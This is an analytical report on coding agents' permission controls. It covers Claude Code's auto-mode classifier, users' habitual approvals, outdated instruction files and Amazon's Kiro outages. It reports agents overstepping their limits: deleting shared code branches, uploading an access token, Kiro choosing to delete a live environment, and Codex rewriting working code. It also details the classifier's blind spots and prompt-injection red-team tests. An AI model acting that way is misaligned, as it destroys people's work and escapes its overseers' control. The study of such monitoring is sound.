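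The likely reasons for the interruptions, which Claude inferred from the session records, are also grounds for some caution. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others people had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they were correcting the agent in roughly 3% of turns. They may also have given it harder work, which would need more input however closely they watched.

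On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not have been pausing at the right moments.

A heavy user's settings may not suit the colleague who inherits them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rates how well each user understood the task. A typical expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, and a novice's to about five. When a session ran into trouble, experts still ended with a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. If an expert sets up a project so that the agent rarely asks for approval, a novice who joins later inherits those settings but is less able to notice when something is going wrong. The study did not test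 this scenario, and a model rated users' understanding by reading the transcripts.

In February Anthropic used its findings to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Six months later it stopped making such approval the default for most of its subscribers.

### Approval by habit

By June 2026, many users were deciding for themselves which actions a coding agent could take without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing approval for shell commands (text commands that control a computer). The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

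Most of these approvals were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed something practically equivalent, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off altogether.

Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. The figure had been 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users' responses to plans, which the agent sometimes presents for approval before it starts work, are more informative. They rejected 39% of those, so they could evidently still object when a question came rarely and concerned something they cared about,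 although some were probably rejecting a design they disliked rather than a danger.

This is roughly what the laboratory experiments predicted for a check that takes effort every time and usually finds nothing. But here the check weakened without anyone being replaced, for some people within a single afternoon.

### What replaced the prompt

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement, hands the approval to a classifier, here a second language model that judges a proposed action before it runs. It works in steps:

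1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check, because people can review edits afterwards in the project's version history.
2. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case at more length and may overrule it.
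4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules on which actions to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk or pushing changes straight into a project's main version. Organisations can add rules and exceptions and list the systems they trust.

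Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for the next.

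### The default from March to December 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option and then made it the default in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Research preview for organisations on the Team plan |
| May | Available to individuals on the Pro plan |
| Early June | Available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, for users who opt in |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
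| 28 September | Default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Planned default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported at the launch that administrators had to approve auto mode before their staff could use it. By the end of September, administrators instead had to choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off if they did not want sessions to start in it. The December version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms that sessions in the terminal or VS Code start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

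The change left in place any default that an administrator had set in managed settings. Users who had chosen a different default themselves kept it, though they might be asked once whether to switch. The new default therefore mostly reached people who had never chosen one, including those who used manual approval only because it was the old default.

Auto mode suspends the broadest standing approvals, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic leaves the suspended approvals in the user's settings file, and they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrower approvals still apply in auto mode. An administrator's rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even with the prompts switched off.

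On 1 July Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that no longer waited indefinitely for a person to answer its questions. If nobody responded within 60 seconds, the agent carried on, according to *Claude Code*, a developer's blog post (Alders, 2026). The documentation explained this only afterwards. Two version numbers later, Anthropic turned the timer off by default, according to the release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). A vendor can change what an agent does when its user is away, and the user may find out only after the agent has continued without an answer.

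The same release renamed the ask-first mode "Manual". Its value in settings files is still "default", although auto mode has replaced it as the default.

### Heavy users, Anthropic's staff and administrators

Three groups moved before the default did, and they had very different means of affecting anyone else.

Heavy users' standing approvals and skipped prompts are a large part of Anthropic's case for the change. Its figures record which settings these users chose but not whether they recommended those settings to others, so most can't be identified as champions. They influenced strangers without trying to, because Anthropic could see their behaviour in aggregate and treated it as a sign that the prompts had failed. Many had chosen to allow nearly everything, but Anthropic put a check back.

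Anthropic's own staff had a more direct influence. Auto mode was already the default for all Claude Code use inside the company when Anthropic announced the change for customers. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, Claude Code's creator said that the team had long used only auto mode and could not imagine going back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic also tuned the classifier that blocks actions partly on a log of internal incidents, such as an agent deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, or uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a test on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

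So a small group of early users at the vendor passed its way of working to customers who had never met it, which no champion in the earlier cases could do. Those employees know the agent better than almost anyone and can talk in person to the people who built it. A hospital's records department might need different rules from a software company, and would have to write them itself.

Administrators had the most power over their own colleagues. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Its software development had previously relied on lists of permitted commands that people maintained by hand. Whoever wrote those lists had been setting the company's norm one command at a time, until a single administrative decision replaced the lists. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether anyone objected, or whether the people who maintained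 the lists had asked for the change.

A managed default sets the mode a session starts in, but people can switch modes while it is running, so 550 employees with the same default may not all work the same way. An administrator can disable auto mode entirely. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a fix in version 2.1.251, since which disabling it also affects sessions already under way.

Two other customers in the announcement, Adobe's merchandising team and Nuro, had moved to letting agents run and reviewing the finished changes, in Nuro's case the next morning. At Gusto, engineers had been so tired of approval prompts that they were moving towards switching off the checks completely. The classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic chose these examples and was unlikely to choose a customer that had gone back to manual approval.

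### How good the evidence for the change is

Anthropic's main experiment involved 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

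| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Neither stopped the other 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

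The gap is too large to explain away, but the test probably made the classifier look better than it is. The testers had none of their own code at risk. The dangerous command was also a substitute that presumably had little to do with the tester's request, which would make it easier to catch, since the classifier compares actions with what the user asked for. Real problems tend to look more like the 52 internal cases, in which the agent went too far while trying to help. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

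The experiment also compared the classifier with only one kind of human oversight, a long series of prompts that Anthropic designed. It doesn't show how well people would do if they were asked five well-chosen questions a day. Users reject 39% of plans, which is some evidence that they might do much better.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm meant something like deleting records from a live database, or worse. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had picked their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they did. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each group.

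Anthropic arranged two outside assessments. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

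Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions, for example on a web page, could take over the agent. None of its 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. With the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three. Because the models resisted nearly every attempt without the classifier, the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

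*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) was written outside Anthropic, but it relies on the company's documentation and not on tests of the classifier that approves actions in place of a person. One of the main risks Soldani identifies is that scheduled work can run with all of a person's connected accounts while this classifier approves the actions. The first question Soldani poses for an organisation is which mode should be the default for each group of staff, and who may change it.

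Anthropic sells the use of its agents, so it gains when they run for longer without stopping. In its announcement, the company says that people in auto mode at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. It justifies the change mainly by showing that the old check had stopped working. Its evidence for this is fairly strong, partly because its critics and heaviest users would probably agree. Each customer, including Garner Health, still has to judge from its own records whether the new check is good enough for its work.

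### What people write in instruction files

Developers use instruction files such as CLAUDE.md to record a project's build process, organisation and coding conventions. Some also include security rules, hoping the agent will follow them.

Soldani says the most persistent mistake in current practice is believing that rules in project files constrain an agent, and writes that "An instruction in a project file is a preference". An organisation that puts its standards in managed settings enforces them, whereas putting them in a project file only records what it intends.

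However, moving the rules into settings is often impossible. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files the built-in permission controls could enforce. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, but when people checked a sample, only about a third of the matches held up. The classifier tended to match a command or file path that a permission rule could block without accounting for the condition attached to it. Permission patterns also cannot enforce rules about content, such as "never commit secrets", because they do not check what is inside a file.

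A champion who writes a careful list of prohibitions may therefore believe that the team has a policy when it mostly has requests.

Teams seldom update these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company code repositories, in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were first added. Some of those files were probably new, and some may still have been accurate. But another study it cites ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories and found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. The checker could only find dead references, so it would have missed files that described abandoned conventions.

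Instruction files go out of date in well-staffed projects too. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to a new version of React, a toolkit for building web pages. For 13 days afterwards, a file of instructions for agents still listed the old version. For 24 days, an instruction file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, included a request to update a document that somebody had already deleted.

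These studies count changes to files without examining who made them, so they don't show how often the author was an early adopter or a champion. But about three-quarters of the company files were never changed after someone wrote the first version.

### An experiment with outdated files

Xu and Wu tested what agents do when an instruction file is wrong. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In every project, the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file told agents to use another. In one project, the file told agents to use "print", which writes a message to the screen, while the code had moved to "logging", a more orderly way of recording messages.

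There were 16 such pairs of conventions. For each pair, some projects used one convention and some used the other, so an agent's own preference for one style could not produce the result. Adding the feature required four or five choices between conventions, and the request never mentioned them.

Claude Code and Codex CLI each worked on every project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the agent had only the project's instruction file. In the other, the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to the user's personal instruction file, directing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

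| Result | Project file only | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Claude Code reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex CLI reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file. Claude Code nearly always noticed the problem and told the user, but still wrote in the old style. In one reply, it described the existing code as going against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault.

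Codex CLI usually followed the instruction file without mentioning the conflict. In a quarter of its runs it also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code, however, followed the file less than half the time on how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration, perhaps because these choices affect whether the program works properly.

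Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The agent's software presents the file as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page. This training also leads the model to follow an outdated line in the instruction file over the code it once described. The added sentence worked because it was also an instruction and specifically addressed this conflict.

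### When the rule outlives its reason

The experiment clearly shows persistence in one sense, because the rule still governed the work after the reason for it had gone. The rules planted in the laboratory groups weakened as newcomers passed them on, but an agent's rule does not weaken in this way because the agent starts every session with the author's exact words. Each time the agent obeys, it also adds code in the old style, which a later reader may take as proof that the rule is current.

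Agents also don't get bored, so an agent told to run a slow set of tests before every change will probably do so each time, while a person will sooner or later skip them. This could reverse the usual disadvantage of burdensome rules, at least for the steps the agent performs. People can still gradually stop doing the steps that need them, such as reading the test report.

However, the experiment tested coding conventions, not deployment norms. An instruction such as "push straight to the main version, nobody reviews this project" might outlast its reason in the same way if a project that began as one person's hobby now handles payments, but Xu and Wu did not test such a case. Claude Code's default classifier rules might well block the push, but nothing comparable would catch an old instruction to skip a test. The experiment's projects were also small and artificial, every relevant line in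 the file was wrong, and nobody was present to answer when the agent noticed a conflict. In ordinary use, a developer who reads Claude Code's report of the conflict can correct the file.

The added sentence has a drawback that the experiment was not designed to show, because the file was always the outdated source. In a real project, the file may be newer than the code if a team has just agreed on a better practice and has not yet converted its old code. Telling the agent to follow existing code would then preserve the habits of whoever wrote that code, against the team's own decision. Xu and Wu suggest that vendors build the rule into their agents, which would apply it to every team, whichever source was right.

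Anthropic asks users to review their instruction files periodically. According to its release notes, in September it added a command that checks these files for advice written for older models. It is harder for such a tool to detect that a rule is outdated for other reasons, for example because the customer who insisted on it left two years ago. Someone on the team has to remember that and be willing to delete a line that a respected colleague wrote.

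## Amazon's Kiro: a usage target, a service interruption and a disputed approval rule

Many Claude Code users loosened the agent's controls without anyone telling them to. At Amazon, the push to use agents came from senior management, which launched a coding agent called Kiro, set a target for how many engineers should use AI every week and tracked the results. The case helps show what champions add when management is already promoting agents.

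The Kiro case is also relevant to data access and oversight, because two sets of outages gave Amazon reasons to change its rules. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and anonymous employees, and Amazon disputes important parts of it.

### A target set by management

Amazon released Kiro in July 2025 and also sells it to outside customers. In November it suggested that its engineers use Kiro instead of other companies' coding tools. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) quotes the internal memo, in which Amazon said it would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to add more from other companies.

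Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a goal of 80% weekly use and says that leaders closely tracked adoption. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) gives the target as more than 80% of developers using AI each week. Other approved tools would presumably count, so unlike the memo, the target pushed engineers towards AI in general rather than Kiro.

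Managers could reportedly use an internal system called Clarity to see which AI tools each employee used and how often they used Kiro. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, citing The Information, adds that Amazon considered AI use in personnel evaluations.

If the reports about evaluations are right, engineers had a career reason to use an agent, but the target gave them no similar reason to check the agent's work.

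### Thirteen hours in December

In mid-December 2025 Cost Explorer stopped working in one part of the world. The service shows customers what they are spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused the interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter.

As The Decoder summarises their account, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that two people normally approve changes, but Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than expected.

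Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, which it called brief without saying how long it lasted. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action and lets users configure what it may do.

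These accounts are easier to reconcile than the argument about them suggests. Three things had to happen for an agent to delete a live system:

1. The agent had to choose deletion as the way to solve the problem.
2. Either a person approved the action at a permission prompt, or someone had already configured the agent to act without asking.
3. The account the agent was using had to have the power to delete the system.

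The Financial Times's sources described the first step and Amazon explained the third. Amazon says somebody had misconfigured the role, which on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Neither account establishes what happened at the second step, which matters most for autonomy. If the engineer clicked "approve", the case resembles the habitual approvals among Claude Code users. If the engineer had switched off the prompt, they had chosen to give the agent more autonomy, and Kiro's default is irrelevant.

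A senior employee's comments to the Financial Times support the second possibility. The employee said engineers had "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". But the employee was describing two incidents together and may not have seen the settings.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A person using that role could have deleted the same system, but it is less clear that they would have done so to fix what may have been a small problem. Still, the argument supports Amazon's choice of remedy, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent chose or how carelessly anyone approved it.

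Employees also described an earlier incident, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Outsiders can't check either account. According to The Decoder, Amazon posted its review of the December incident internally, and The Stack reports that the company publishes only about one full post-mortem a year.

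### The retail outages of March 2026

The March outages affected a different part of the company, Amazon's own online shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shop's website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. One of them left shoppers unable to access checkout, prices or their account information for six hours.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carries the Financial Times report, quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note listed new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established"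 as a contributing factor. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and that AWS was not involved.

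Part of this disagreement may come from the two sides counting different incidents. The trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers outages over about a week. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes had caused trouble in the autumn. The deletion doesn't show which side is right, since someone might have removed the line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

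The wiki is a small example of guidance that stayed in use after it became inaccurate, like the stale instruction files that coding agents followed. Here an engineer could have rejected the agent's advice before it affected the website, but did not, probably because the engineer had no easy way of knowing that the advice came from an outdated page.

### Which review rules Amazon confirms

The Financial Times also reported a new rule, which The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes as requiring a senior engineer to sign off all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need such approval, and said in its own statement that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

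Other reports describe a broader measure. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices" to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. The practices covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers and required two reviews for each change. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the same number of systems and says the company denied that AI-written code was to blame.

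This measure may explain the contradiction. If two people had to review every change to those systems, the rule would cover AI-assisted work without being specific to AI. Amazon's denial would then be accurate, even though engineers who used AI would face more scrutiny than before.

| Measure | Where it applies | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review for production access | AWS, after the December incident | Confirmed |
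| Updated internal guidance | Retail, after the March outages | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off for juniors' AI-assisted changes | Retail, reported in March | Denied |
| 90 days of extra review on about 335 systems | Retail, reported in March | Known from leaked documents |

Production means the live systems that customers use, not test copies. Amazon says peer review is one of "numerous safeguards" it added after December, but The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The wording also doesn't make clear what the peer reviews. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access, they have not reviewed the commands an agent then runs with it.

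The sign-off rule, had it existed, would probably have required senior engineers to review most changes by junior staff, because if four in five developers use AI every week, most of those changes are likely to be AI-assisted to some degree. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, though nobody has published how many of those people reviewed code. The rule might have been as unworkable as the two-person review at GMT, the German firm.

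### What engineers changed from below

Employees had their clearest success over the choice of tools. In early 2026 Amazon required formal approval before teams could use outside coding tools such as Claude Code on production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Engineers objected that the rule slowed them down. Villpress reports that nearly 1,500 employees endorsed a request on an internal forum to approve Claude Code more widely. Some pointed out that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, expected them to recommend Claude Code to customers but discouraged them from using it.

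Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* recounts that Amazon gave way in May and allowed both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Amazon said then that 83% of its engineers used Kiro, so most of the people asking for a choice may well have been using the official tool too. That same month Microsoft was withdrawing most of its engineers' Claude Code licences. Early users' enthusiasm did not decide the matter at either company, but at Amazon enough of them objected together, and management perhaps had weaker reasons for refusing.

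This is mainly evidence about use, and to a small extent about data access, because the approval process governed which outside agents could work on live code. It does not show that the people who wanted Claude Code had any view on how closely to supervise it.

Another group of employees reinforced management's push by building KiroRank, an unofficial leaderboard that scored colleagues on their activity in Kiro, whether or not anyone needed the result. Some people then set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon paid for the computing. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company closed the leaderboard in May. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for running up one's AI use for its own sake.) The Miami Herald quotes Treadwell telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", and reports Amazon's comment that nobody had intended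 the dashboard to encourage that.

Management revised its measures but kept them. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that usage figures were "deeply flawed" and that turning them into targets could increase costs and complexity. Terkowitz said that engineers who found that AI did not help their work should document why, and called this "a finding, not a failing". Managers were to find out why the lightest users held back and whether the heaviest users delivered correspondingly more.

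But Terkowitz also defended the figures, saying they correlate with results that matter. That correlation could arise because teams that were already good at delivering software were quicker to take up AI. Tilo reports that Amazon has adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and that the 80% target is still in place. The memo left open whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

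Terkowitz declined to define good practice with AI, because any definition would look outdated within a year and might discourage the company from changing its methods. That worry is reasonable, but in March the briefing note had listed missing best practices as a cause of outages. Without a company definition, teams will presumably follow whichever colleagues seem to know what they are doing, which gives champions more influence than the top-down launch would suggest.

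### Which norms the incidents replaced

Amazon's remedies matched its explanations. It blamed the December interruption on a role with too much access and tightened access, then after March it blamed outdated advice and updated its guidance. An organisation that had traced the December interruption to the agent's autonomy might instead have barred agents from deleting live systems, or required a person to watch them. A company's explanation of an incident may therefore matter as much as the incident itself, and the people who give that explanation are often the ones who promoted the tool.

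Amazon has since given agents more autonomy in at least some kinds of work. In August it released Kiro Crew, which lets developers hand tasks to several agents at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) lists incident investigation among the jobs that can continue without active supervision. The senior employee had complained about something similar, although investigating a fault is safer than repairing it if the agent has read-only access.

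In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) described how thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer, where a mistake would not delete a customer's service. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports an interview with Kathy Kam, a director of engineering at AWS, about how agents move engineers' attention to planning and design decisions before the work starts. An engineer who divided an eight-hour day equally among 50 agents would have less than ten minutes for each, so much of the oversight would have to come from the plan, automated tests and limits on each agent's access.

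Amazon was well placed to learn from its outages. Its teams have reviewed errors through a standing process for more than two decades, so someone was already responsible for turning incidents into rules. Technology users tend to change their habits only in brief periods, such as after an incident, and a company without a review process may miss the chance to change them. Both confirmed changes came quickly. Amazon announced the AWS safeguards about two months after the interruption and the updated guidance within days of the retail outages.

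It is harder to show that the incidents replaced norms set by early users. If most changes at AWS already needed approval from two people, mandatory peer review closed a gap in an existing rule. Nobody has reported who gave the engineer such a broad role, or whether colleagues commonly ran Kiro that way. If they did, a local habit had developed despite the official default, and a champion may have started it. Otherwise, the engineer's permissions were an isolated mistake.

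It is also unclear whether the extra reviews in retail lasted beyond the 90 days, which would have ended around June. Based on the laboratory experiments, such burdensome rules are likely to fade, and Treadwell called the reviews temporary from the start. The peer review at AWS has a better chance of lasting if software refuses access until a colleague approves it. Even then, colleagues could start approving requests as automatically as Claude Code's users approved its prompts.
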